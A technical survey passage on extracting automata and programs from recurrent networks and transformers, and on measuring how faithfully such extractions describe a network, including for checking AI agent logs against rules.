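*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns the nested structure directly instead of inferring it from a series of DFAs. It targets *visibly pushdown* languages, in which each input symbol always pushes onto the stack, always pops from it or always leaves it unchanged. This excludes some context-free languages, such as aⁿbaⁿ, where a would have to push before the b and pop after it (Muškardin and Burgstaller, *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, 2025).

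In return, an algorithm can check requirements that involve nesting, such as a rule that every subtask must close before the task that opened it. This is possible because visibly pushdown languages with the same division of symbols are closed under intersection and complement, as regular languages are. The algorithm can therefore determine whether one language is contained in another by checking whether any string belongs to the first but not the second.

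Barbot and colleagues turn each balanced string into a tree. Each opening symbol becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds everything between the opening symbol and its matching closing symbol, and the right branch holds that closing symbol and everything after it. For aabb, with a as the opening symbol, the left branch of the outer a contains the inner ab and the right branch contains the last b. A tree automaton reads such a tree from the leaves upwards, giving each node a state that depends on its symbol and its children's states. Finitely many states are enough for any depth of nesting, and a version of L* for trees can learn the automaton.

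Barbot and colleagues searched for counterexamples by combining random sampling with A*, a search method they ran on the network's vectors. They described the results as good but preliminary. When a reader asked about algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata without trees, Barbot and colleagues replied that such algorithms might need fewer queries, but that they had not yet compared the approaches in practice.

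Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replaced the search with random sampling of trees, so the method needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs and also works on transformers. The grammar they extracted from a transformer trained on one kind of bracket was exactly that of balanced brackets.

The network, however, had not learned balanced brackets. The original method assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string and does not test this. Da Silva and Yovine tested the 78 unbalanced strings that came up during the extraction, and the network accepted 33. They then built a learner that uses the network's answers on unbalanced strings, and the network accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 that this learner tried. About half had too many opening brackets and the rest had too many closing ones.

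With one kind of bracket and no other symbols, the grammar of balanced brackets generates every string that the original method queries. The method would therefore extract the same flawless grammar from a network that accepted every string. Da Silva and Yovine included an artificial target of this kind, with one neutral symbol added, and the original method extracted a two-state tree automaton from it. Great depth did not cause these errors, since the trees in the transformer experiment were at most five levels deep.

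Other learners for this class have a similar limitation. Muškardin and Burgstaller learn from a fixed set of labelled strings. They first delete every unbalanced string, then mark each closing symbol with the opening symbol it matches, which turns the language into a regular one, and apply ordinary state merging. The deletion is reasonable when the source is known to be visibly pushdown, but if the labels came from a network, it would remove any evidence that the network accepts unbalanced strings. Jia and Tan's *V-Star* (2024), which adapts L* to formats such as JSON and XML and infers the nesting structure itself, also produces grammars that describe only balanced strings.

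Da Silva and Yovine's learner returns a tree automaton that also covers unbalanced strings. For the transformer, this automaton had 53 states, compared with two for the original method. If the network accepts even one unbalanced string, no grammar of the original kind matches it. Finding no such string would prove much less, because the unbalanced strings the learner tries depend on its earlier steps and are not a random sample.

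## How far does extraction scale, and does it reach language models?

Extraction methods can work with the state vector of a recurrent network, but today's language models are transformers, which have no state vector. A transformer computes a separate vector for every position in its input. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at that position matches a "key" computed at each of the others. A transformer can therefore look up an earlier symbol when needed, without having summarised the input in advance.

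Methods that use a state abstraction need a state vector, so anyone applying them to a transformer has to decide what will serve as its state. Learners that use only the network's verdicts don't require this choice. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won the TAYSIR competition with learners of this kind.

### Choosing a state

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applies Weiss and colleagues' combination of L* and a state abstraction, using the activations just before the output layer. Its version extracts *Moore machines*, which are DFAs with a label on each state instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

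These activations are a weaker kind of state than a recurrent network's vector. A recurrent network that holds the same vector after two strings responds identically to every continuation. A transformer can have the same final activations after two strings and still respond differently later, because attention reads the earlier symbols again. In the office example, the network accepts both the empty log and the log a. A transformer could have identical final activations after both and still reject r s but accept a r s, because it can look up the approval when the program sends the message.

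Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, instead train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. Their transformers classify a string using the final vector of a special marker placed at its start, and the recurrent network learns to reproduce this vector and the transformer's classification. They then use Weiss and colleagues' method to extract a DFA from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA's states correspond to regions of the recurrent network's vector space, not the transformer's, and that the extra network is unnecessary.

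| | Adriaensen and Maene | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | One layer, four attention heads, 16 dimensions | BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT designs, 32 dimensions |
| Training data per language | 10,000 strings of length 32 | On the order of 1,000 strings of various lengths |
| Languages | 7 | 16 |
| Main result | Exact target machine in 19 of 21 runs | 100% agreement with the transformer for 8 languages |

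Adriaensen and Maene's successful extractions each took at most 0.3 seconds, but their main experiment was an easy case. They trained the transformers to output the target machine's current state, so every state has its own label and L* can distinguish all the states from its first column. If the transformer is correct on short strings, L* finds the whole machine without needing a counterexample. Extraction would take much more work if many states shared a verdict, as in the office example.

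One of the seven languages, parity, contains the strings with an odd number of 1s. On strings of length 100, the transformers trained on parity got 46% of the last ten positions right and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The method still returned the exact parity machine in two of three runs. Over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 50% of those last ten positions. L* and the abstraction had compared short strings, on which the transformers made no mistakes.

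In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings of only 1s, the transformers got none of the last ten positions right on a mixed test set, but the extracted machines reproduced the transformers' answers perfectly. These machines were the target automaton without its rejecting state. In the office example, that state corresponds to *bad*, so a network trained only on permitted logs may never learn to recognise a violation.

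Zhang and colleagues' results also depend on how well the transformer had learned the language. Besides the eight perfect cases, agreement was 95% to 99% for three languages the transformer had learned fairly well, and 69% to 76% for four it had not learned, such as binary numbers divisible by three. The automata for the poorly learned languages had around 30 states, although the target languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. Adriaensen and Maene also got large automata from transformers that generalised badly, and point out that exact learners such as L* tolerate noise poorly.

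Their figures for parity are hard to interpret. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, but the DFA extracted from that recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. The DFA must therefore have disagreed with the recurrent network on about half the strings. One possible explanation is that the transformer classified almost every string the same way. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would then be about 50%, as it was, and a DFA with one state would match it.

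### Programs instead of automata

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts a program instead of an automaton. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. In the paper's dialect, *select* scores pairs of positions, *aggregate* averages earlier values using those scores, an element-wise operation transforms the value at each position separately, and *project* turns the result into scores for the next symbol.

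They first translate the transformer's weights into an equivalent program. This requires replacing layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose factor depends on the input, with a fixed linear step that barely changes the outputs. The program has a separate variable for each path information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove every part that hardly affects the output, and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple ones such as "same symbol" or "one position earlier".

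Pruning can make a program much shorter. The full program to find the most frequent symbol in a string had 56 lines for a one-layer transformer and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one. Pruning cut both to three lines, which count each symbol's occurrences and output the most common symbol.

A four-line program describes a transformer trained on balanced brackets with nesting up to depth 4, where a opens and b closes. The transformer computes the shares of a's, b's and the start marker in the input so far. After a a b, these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The marker appears only once, so its share can serve as a unit. The shares of a and b differ by one unit, so the current depth is 1. The program allows another a if the difference is below four units, a b if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

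This program does not record the order of the brackets. After the invalid string b a, the shares are equal again, so it would allow the string to end. It rejects b a only because it does not allow b as the first symbol. Anyone using such a program as a checker would have to test every step, not just the last one.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to four layers and 256 dimensions, on strings of up to about 50 symbols. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the transformer's predictions at every relevant position for at least 90% of strings of up to 150 symbols.

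| Tasks | Transformer also accurate on longer strings | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 11 | All 8 |
| Regular languages | 14 of 17 | 9 of the 14 |

They decompiled none of the transformers for the six tasks on which the transformers did not generalise to longer strings. For each task, however, they had chosen the transformer that generalised best from many trained with different settings. When they fixed the settings and trained ten transformers from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they could decompile 56 of the 80.

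Limiting the comparison to shorter strings does not always help. Six transformers were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer strings. Three of them could be decompiled when the program and transformer were compared only on strings up to length 50. For the other three, linearising layer normalisation still left almost no match.

Programs and automata succeed on different problems. Program extraction failed on five of the regular languages on which the models generalised, each time because of layer normalisation. One of these, the language of strings without three 0s in a row, needs only a four-state DFA, and Zhang and colleagues extracted the correct one from BERT. But no DFA can find the most frequent symbol in strings of every length, because the counts have no upper limit.

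A program is also harder to check than a DFA. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) describe a class of transformers whose attention averages over all the positions that match best. No algorithm can always determine whether such a transformer accepts at least one string. A person may still be able to prove something about a short program if it is simple enough, but no general method exists like the parallel search that settles such questions for two DFAs.

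### What an automaton costs

Some rules are easy to compute with attention but need an enormous DFA. One example is the rule that accepts a string of a's and b's if its 30th symbol from the end is an a. A transformer with information about positions can look back 29 places from the last symbol and read the answer.

A DFA reads from left to right without information about when the string will end, so its state must record the last 30 symbols. Suppose two strings of length 30 differ at position i. Appending the same i − 1 symbols to both makes position i the 30th from the end, so one of the resulting strings belongs to the language and the other does not. Each of the 2³⁰ strings of length 30 therefore needs its own state, and the minimal DFA has 1,073,741,824 states.

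A large vocabulary also slows extraction. Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary may contain 100,000 of them. Suppose a model behaved exactly like a DFA with only 100 states. The L* table needs a row for every state followed by every token, which makes about 10 million rows. It needs at most 100 columns and at least seven, because six yes-or-no columns can distinguish only 64 states. The table would have between 70 million and 1 billion entries. At 1,000 verdicts per second, filling it would take between 19 hours and 12 days, not counting the search for counterexamples.

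So a large vocabulary makes L* slow but not impossible to run. The number of states is the greater obstacle. A model whose output depends only on the last 1,000 tokens is a finite-state machine, with one state for each possible content of that window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such states. Many of them may lead to the same future behaviour and could be merged, but the resulting automaton might still be too large to write down. In the 30th-symbol language, for example, no states can be merged.

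### Transformers that are exactly automata

For some idealised transformers, an exact automaton always exists. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study transformers with *hard attention*, which copies the vector from the single best-matching position instead of averaging. Each position can attend only to the positions on one side of it, excluding itself, and the input does not include position numbers. These transformers recognise exactly the *star-free* languages, which can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition.

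Equivalently, a language is star-free if its minimal DFA is *counter-free*, meaning that for some number k, reading any string k times in a row from any state leads to the same state as reading it k + 1 times. Parity fails this test because repeated 1s keep switching the DFA between its two states. The office assistant's rule passes because no string, when repeated, makes the automaton alternate between clean and holding. The symbol r takes both states to holding, and a takes both to clean.

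Hard attention leads to a finite machine because only a finite number of different vectors are possible, however long the string is. With four symbols, there are four different vectors before the first layer. Each layer combines a position's vector with the vector it copies from an earlier position, or with nothing if there is no earlier position. There are therefore at most 4 × 5 = 20 different vectors after one layer, 20 × 21 = 420 after two and 176,820 after three.

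An automaton can follow the first layer by storing only the best-matching earlier symbol for each of the four possible queries, which gives at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The second layer has up to 20 possible queries, each with 21 possible answers, so by the same argument there are at most 21²⁰ combinations, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶. Each new symbol either leaves a stored match in place or replaces it, which is roughly why the machine cannot count in cycles.

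Lin and Barcelo note that this equivalence makes verification possible in principle. One can convert a transformer of this kind into an automaton, then use standard algorithms to check whether it accepts at least one string or meets a requirement. The conversion works from the weights, so it requires no sampling and leaves no equivalence query unanswered.

However, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the automaton can be astronomically large. The paper constructs transformers that accept only strings containing a correct binary counter, such as 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each number. A counter with N digits labels 2ᴺ letters, which can act as the memory of a simulated computer. For some of these computers, the number of steps grows doubly exponentially with N, roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ. A transformer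 whose size grows only polynomially with N can check a record of the whole run.

The shortest string that such a transformer accepts then has doubly exponential length. An equivalent automaton needs more states than that string has symbols, by Rabin and Scott's bound on the shortest accepted string. For N = 10, 2 to the power 2ᴺ has 309 digits. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that a doubly exponential number of states is always enough. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. These are all worst-case results, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such counters.

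The equivalence with star-free languages does not carry over directly to trained language models, partly because they use *softmax* attention, which gives some weight to every visible position. Softmax attention that weights all positions equally can compute the share of a's in the input, which has infinitely many possible values. Softmax transformers can use this to recognise the strings with more a's than b's, a language that no DFA accepts. With information about positions, they can also express parity, which is regular but not star-free.

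Rounding restores a link to automata because a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many values. In their work on probability distributions, Yang and colleagues cite a proof that softmax transformers with fixed precision recognise only some of the star-free languages when classifying whole strings. They show that the same transformers can express more when they generate a string one symbol at a time, as language models do, so a result about classifiers may not hold for generators.

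A network may also be able to express a language that is hard for it to learn. Some softmax transformer computes parity, but Lin and Barcelo report that training one to do so accurately seems extremely difficult. Flipping any one symbol changes a string's parity, and recent work suggests that this sensitivity makes the language hard to learn. Because an equivalence theorem only gives the limits of what is possible with some setting of the weights, extraction is still necessary to find out what a particular trained network does.

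### One attention layer as a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues deal with softmax attention directly, by rewriting it as a recurrence. For a fixed query q, attention gives position j, with key kⱼ and value vⱼ, the weight wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ), and its output is the weighted average of the values. One can compute this average in a single pass, keeping only the total weight G and the average F so far:

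Gᵢ = Gᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ

Fᵢ = (Gᵢ₋₁ / Gᵢ) Fᵢ₋₁ + (wᵢ / Gᵢ) vᵢ

For example, if two positions have weights 1 and 3 and values 0 and 1, F is 0 after the first position and 3/4 after the second. After the last position, F is the output of the attention layer. (Agarwal and colleagues' final step divides by the total weight again, which would make the result wrong, since F is already an average.)

The query q comes from the last token, but a recurrent network has to update its state as each token arrives, whether or not it is the last. When another token follows, the query changes, and the totals for the old query are wrong for the new one.

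This problem is easy to solve for a single layer without information about positions, because the query then depends only on the last token. One can keep a separate pair of totals for each token in the vocabulary and use the pair for the actual last token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 pairs. In a second layer, the query can depend on the whole input so far, so the vocabulary size no longer limits the number of possible queries. Agarwal and colleagues treat only one layer.

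Agarwal and colleagues then apply spectral extraction to the recurrence, using every string up to some length θ as both a prefix and a suffix in the Hankel matrix. With four symbols and θ = 10, there are about 1.4 million such strings, so the matrix has about 2 × 10¹² entries. With 100,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 10²⁰. They acknowledge that this exponential growth kept them from testing the method on real transformers, and suggest reducing the computation by sampling, as Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian did for recurrent networks.

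A larger matrix would not always lead to an exact automaton, because even very simple attention can have a Hankel matrix of infinite rank. For example, a layer might output the share of a's in the string. The entry for the prefix aⁱ and the suffix bʲ is then i/(i + j). The rows for a and aa begin (1/2, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/2), and neither is a multiple of the other. More generally, the first n rows and columns have rank n for every n, by a standard result on matrices of this form. So no weighted automaton with finitely many states can compute this share for all strings, although one can approximate it up to a chosen length.

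Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a known weighted automaton. The test treats the model as a black box, so it would apply to a transformer of any depth. But the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of strings up to length θ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and θ = 2, it would need hundreds of millions of samples, and almost all useful text is longer than two tokens.

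### Restricting the language model

Automata-based verification of practical language models "has remained elusive", as Agarwal and colleagues put it. Automaton learners become more practical when a program restricts what the model can output, and Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues designed their 2024 learner for this setting.

A DFA can express the restriction by listing the permitted symbols at each point. The program sets the probability of all other symbols to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The learner then handles only the permitted symbols. If there are four of them, an automaton with 100 states needs a table with 401 rows instead of 10 million. An agent's log of named actions has a similarly small alphabet.

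The extracted automaton describes the model and the restriction together, which can be misleading. Suppose that at some point the model gives r a probability of 0.0008 and s a probability of 0.0002, and almost all the rest to ordinary text that the restriction forbids. After rescaling, r has a probability of 80% and s has 20%. These numbers are correct for the restricted system, but the unrestricted model would produce r or s at that point only about once in a thousand times. This does not matter if the system always runs with the restriction, but if it sometimes runs without it, the automaton does not describe most of what the model would do.

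Restricting the alphabet also doesn't guarantee a manageable number of states, because the model may still use distant symbols in ways that require a separate state for each combination. The 30th-symbol example has this problem with an alphabet of only two symbols.

For unrestricted language models, researchers have extracted descriptions of parts of the network instead. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. GPT-2 small is a pretrained language model from 2019 with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, much larger than the transformers that Adriaensen and Maene or Huang and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to language models. They consider it unlikely that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but think that one might contain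 simple programs for individual tasks.

Friedman and colleagues first trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for rules that predict when a feature in the output of an attention head is active. The simplest kind, a skip-gram rule, activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" came earlier. Other rules suppress a feature when a certain token is present, or depend on which of two patterns is more frequent.

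About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the approximation was generally worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all, with none in between. The rules predict single features, not the model's output, so together they do not describe what GPT-2 small will write.

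Even a complete and accurate set of such rules might be impossible to write out as an automaton. Suppose a feature has 100 skip-gram rules, each with its own first token and its own second token. A DFA that predicts the feature must track which of the 100 first tokens have appeared, since any of the second tokens may come next. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the DFA needs more than 10³⁰ states.

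## How is faithfulness measured?

Researchers usually report an extraction's success as the percentage of test strings on which two verdicts agree. The percentage depends on which verdicts they compare and where the strings come from.

### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the probability that the extracted automaton and the network classify a test string the same way. *Accuracy*, measured separately for each machine, is the probability that it classifies a test string as the intended target does. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that improving one can worsen the other. When the network misclassifies a string, an automaton that makes the same mistake loses accuracy, while one that classifies the string correctly loses fidelity.

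When the outputs are yes or no, the automaton and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network errs on 5% of strings, an automaton that matches the target perfectly has a fidelity of 95%. To reach 100%, it would have to misclassify the same 5%. In general, the rate of disagreement is at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum. This is why Omlin and Giles's nearly perfect automata could not be faithful to their error-prone networks.

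Zhou concludes that the right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a readable and reliable classifier should judge the automaton by its accuracy, not its fidelity, while someone who wants to know what the network does should judge it by fidelity and has no use for an automaton that outperforms the network. Fidelity is therefore the right measure when checking a network that will stay in use.

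A large gap in accuracy can still reveal low fidelity. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied transformers with a restricted design that can be translated automatically into Python. During training, such a transformer can mix several options at each choice, but the translation has to pick one. At one point in training, a model for adding numbers got 90.50% of sums right, while the Python program extracted from it got 14.16% right. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least about three-quarters of the sums.

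Fidelity is less informative when the network and the automaton are both highly accurate. If both are perfect on the test set, fidelity on that set is automatically 100%. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* therefore measured fidelity for networks trained on data in which four strings were mislabelled. Fidelity on the test set was at least 89% in 13 of 15 cases, but it was only 40% for one network that was itself about 99% accurate. Each case was a single trial with 20 clusters, and fidelity for the type of network that scored 40% rose when the researchers allowed more clusters.

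### Where the test strings come from

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* describes the common practice of measuring fidelity on uniformly random strings. But if a network accepts one string in a million, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with it on 99.9999% of such strings.

Automata like this turn up in practice. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM network to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols. Applying k-means clustering to it produced an automaton that rejects every string. Fewer than one random string in a million is an email address. If the network accepted only addresses, this automaton would have a fidelity above 99.9999% on random strings, and 50% on a set split equally between addresses and other strings.

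Longer strings can make the problem worse. In the office example, about 43% of random logs of ten actions obey the approval rule, but only about 0.005% of those with 100 actions do. The automaton that rejects everything would therefore agree with a network that follows the rule exactly on about 57% of logs at length 10 and 99.995% at length 100.

**Balanced sets** contain equal numbers of strings that the network accepts and rejects, so an automaton that rejects everything scores only 50%. But they can hide the opposite error, accepting too many strings. Suppose an automaton accepts everything the network accepts, plus 1% of what the network rejects. Its fidelity on a balanced set is 99.5%. But if the network accepts one random string in a million, for every random string that both accept, there are about 10,000 that only the automaton accepts. Reporting agreement separately for the strings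 the network accepts and those it rejects is safer.

Someone also has to produce the accepted strings. Weiss and colleagues wrote a generator for valid email addresses and created negative examples by applying up to nine random edits to valid addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Using their extraction method, they still found within seconds that the network accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @ sign.

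**Separate samples for each length** show whether agreement declines as strings grow. The longest strings dominate a single sample drawn uniformly from all strings up to a maximum length. With four symbols, about three-quarters of those strings have the maximum length. Weiss and colleagues tested 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths, but the two-state automaton they extracted from a network trained on a five-state language still agreed with the network on at least 78% of strings at every length. Such figures are easier to judge next to the score of the best one-state automaton, which gives every string the same verdict.

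**Strings from the network itself** are available when the network is a language model. The statistical test that Agarwal and colleagues propose uses only such samples. These samples reflect what the model tends to write, but they reveal errors in only one direction, because they can't include strings that the automaton generates and the model never would. To find those, one should sample from the automaton too. A classifier does not generate strings, so the nearest equivalent is a record of the inputs it receives in use.

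**Small mutations** of accepted strings test the boundary between acceptance and rejection. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* took strings of length 200 that both a network and the target DFA accepted, and searched for a single insertion, deletion or substitution that changed the network's classification but not the DFA's. On the third Tomita language, a simple recurrent network that had done well on short strings failed this test for 96% of the accepted strings. Four networks of other types passed for every string. A string of this length has hundreds of one-edit variants, and a single disagreement between the network and the DFA is enough to fail, so the score reflects the worst variant rather than the typical one. The same procedure measures fidelity when an extracted automaton replaces the target DFA.

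### Length and scale

Some machines give an output at every step. If such an automaton agrees with the network at each step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, the two agree throughout a 1,000-step run with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Real errors are rarely independent, so per-step agreement doesn't determine how often the automaton and the network agree on a whole run. An average per-step agreement of 0.999 means an average of one disagreement per 1,000-step run. If every run contains exactly one disagreement, the two never agree on a whole run. If all the disagreements fall in one run out of every thousand, the two agree on 99.9% of runs. Any rate in between is also possible.

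Lee and colleagues found errors of both kinds when they compared programs with the correct answers. On addition, the best model in their initial experiments got 75.12% of output symbols right but only 2.73% of complete answers. Independent errors would have left more than 20% of complete answers right, so the errors were spread over nearly all the answers. On strings of 15 brackets of two kinds, 99.35% of outputs and 95.75% of complete answers were right. Independent errors would have left about 91% of complete answers right, so the errors were concentrated in fewer strings.

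An automaton with 99.98% fidelity would still disagree with its network about 200,000 times in a billion uses, assuming the inputs resemble the test strings. Weiss and colleagues' automata for balanced parentheses reached that fidelity, but someone could make them disagree with the network almost every time by submitting valid strings nested more than eight deep.

A random test can also miss rare errors. Lee and colleagues trained a model to report how often each symbol occurs in its input. The extracted program scored perfectly on the sampled test set, but on seven copies of the symbol 4 it answered six. It had counted correctly, but no training example had required the answer seven, so seven was not among its possible outputs. The researchers then ran another model with the same configuration on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols and found 42 errors, or about one in 8,000. A test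 on 2,000 random inputs from this set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

Testing every short string removes the sampling error, but only up to the chosen length. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) checks agreement on all strings of up to six symbols and treats equivalence on all strings as a separate question. If two DFAs disagree, they disagree on some string shorter than their total number of states, so this check would be enough to decide whether two DFAs with seven states between them are equivalent. A trained network has no comparable limit of a practical size.

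The published figures below come from very different test sets:

| Network | Test strings | Fidelity of the extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| GRU and LSTM, balanced parentheses (Weiss and colleagues) | Training sets, nesting up to depth 11 | 99.98% |
| LSTM, digits 1 to 5 in order among letters (Weiss and colleagues) | Training set, half of it valid | 100% |
| The same LSTM | Random strings, sampled by length | Over 99.9% |
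| LSTM, email addresses (Weiss and colleagues) | Training set, half of it valid | Close to chance |
| Five recurrent designs, three Tomita languages (*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*) | Test set for each language | 40% to 100% |

The automaton for the digits had 118 states, and the extraction reached its time limit before the method found it equivalent to the network. The automaton for email addresses had 134 states, so a large automaton is not necessarily faithful.

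Comparisons on the same data are more informative than comparisons between rows. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) compares two ways of building an automaton from clusters, using artificial languages and film reviews. Fidelity was 52% to about 65% when the automaton kept only the most frequent move from each cluster, and 82% to over 95% when it kept all the moves with their probabilities.

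### Distances between probabilities

When the network and the automaton both output probabilities, faithfulness depends on how close their distributions are. Let P(x) be the network's probability for a string x and Q(x) the automaton's.

- *Total variation* is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of strings. Agarwal and colleagues use the same sum without the factor of ½.
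- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over the strings that the network produces.
- *Perplexity* is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ Q over the symbols in a test sample, with Q here the automaton's probability for each symbol given those before it. If the sample comes from the network, the lowest expected perplexity is the network's own.
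- *Ranking scores* compare the order in which the two machines place the possible next symbols. The simplest one records how often they agree on the most likely symbol. Others compare the top five, with less weight on the lower places.

All of these can hide a rare but large error. Suppose that at some point in a log, the office assistant's network sends a forbidden message with probability one in 1,000 and otherwise does something neutral. The table shows the scores at that step for an automaton that puts the probability at one in a million, and for another that puts it at zero:

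| Measure | One in a million | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 0.0085 bits | Infinite |
| Perplexity, compared with the network's own | 0.6% higher | Infinite |
| Same most likely action | Yes | Yes |

An automaton that understates the probability of a forbidden message by a factor of 1,000 still scores very well on every measure. If the same choice came up 1,000 times in a run, the network would send a forbidden message in about 63% of runs, but the automaton would predict 0.1%.

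KL divergence and perplexity do identify the automaton that rules out the message, but only if the message appears in the sample. A sample of 500 such steps omits it about 61% of the time. KL divergence also depends on direction. If P and Q are exchanged, the divergence for this automaton is only 0.0014 bits, because the average is then over strings that the automaton produces.

Some studies also leave rare symbols out of the calculation. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares language models with simplified replacements, which are not automata. One replacement chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. The study computes KL divergence over only 100 top-scoring tokens, so an error on a rarer token may not count. A better check for a forbidden action is to compare the two machines' probabilities for that action directly.

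### Replay fitness and precision

Sometimes only logs are available, and the network cannot be queried. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata from logs of AI agents and measure *replay fitness*. They run each log through the automaton, calculate the share of steps for which the automaton has a move, and average this share over all logs.

A machine with one state and a loop for every action can follow any log, so its fitness is 1. In the office example, it would follow both r s and r a s. Cho and colleagues got such a machine from EDSM, a state-merging algorithm that relies on examples of invalid strings to keep states apart. It was given only real logs, so it merged all the states into one.

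Fitness also gives partial credit, so with logs of 100 actions, an average fitness of 0.999 can mean that one log in ten contains a step the automaton cannot follow.

Cho and colleagues define *precision* as the share of invalid logs that the automaton rejects, which fitness does not measure. The one-state machine has a precision of zero. Real logs contain no labelled invalid examples, so the researchers had to make some, and the measured precision depends on how they made them. On the data sets they tested, their automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled logs, but only 61% to 98% of logs with a single action deleted. Some of those shortened logs may be sequences that the agent could produce, in which case accepting them is correct.

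### Agreement inside the network

An automaton can match a network's outputs on every test string even if its states correspond to nothing inside the network. Researchers check whether the states correspond to anything by intervening in the network as it runs.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes such a test for transformers. It uses pairs of inputs, a recipient and a donor, that the state abstraction assigns to the same state at some position. The test replaces the recipient's internal vector at that position with the donor's and uses KL divergence to measure how much the network's output changes. If the two vectors differ only in ways that do not affect the output, the output should hardly change.

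The test also needs donors from other states. Without them, a vector that the network doesn't use would pass perfectly, because replacing it would never change anything. The evidence for the abstraction is the gap between the effects of same-state and different-state swaps. In X, this gap was large when the visible symbols gave strong clues about the hidden state and tiny when they gave weak ones.

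If swaps within a state have smaller effects than swaps between states, that does not prove that the network has separate states. Clustering groups nearby vectors, so a donor from the same state usually changes the vector less. If the network stored a continuous quantity and someone cut its range into four arbitrary pieces, swaps within a piece would still tend to have smaller effects. Comparing donors at equal distances from the recipient would help to show whether separate states or distance alone explains the difference.

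In a related test, X replaces the vector with the average of all the vectors in a chosen state and checks whether the output matches the automaton's prediction for that state. The network may never produce this average itself, so its response may be unrepresentative. Using vectors taken from real inputs instead reduces this problem. Repeating the clustering on an untrained network also helps, because the input and the architecture alone can produce groups that look like states.

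Swapping a recurrent network's whole state vector gives the same result as running the network on the donor's string followed by the recipient's continuation, so no intervention is needed. In a transformer, later layers still have access to the earlier symbols after a swap at one layer and position, so the result can differ from an ordinary run on either input.

In both cases, the continuation has to be long enough. In the office example, swapping *start* and *approved* would seem harmless unless the continuation included r s.

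## What can an automaton prove about the network?

A fidelity score describes the strings that someone has tested. A proof about the network also has to cover strings that nobody has run, and how many it covers depends on what connects the automaton to the network. Suppose a parallel search shows that the extracted automaton never breaks a rule:

| What connects the automaton to the network | What follows for the network |
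|---|---|
| Only the extraction procedure | Nothing certain |
| Agreement on a random sample | With high confidence, it rarely breaks the rule on strings from the same source |
| Agreement on every string up to length n | It never breaks the rule on strings of up to n symbols |
| A proof that the automaton includes everything the network can do | It never breaks the rule |

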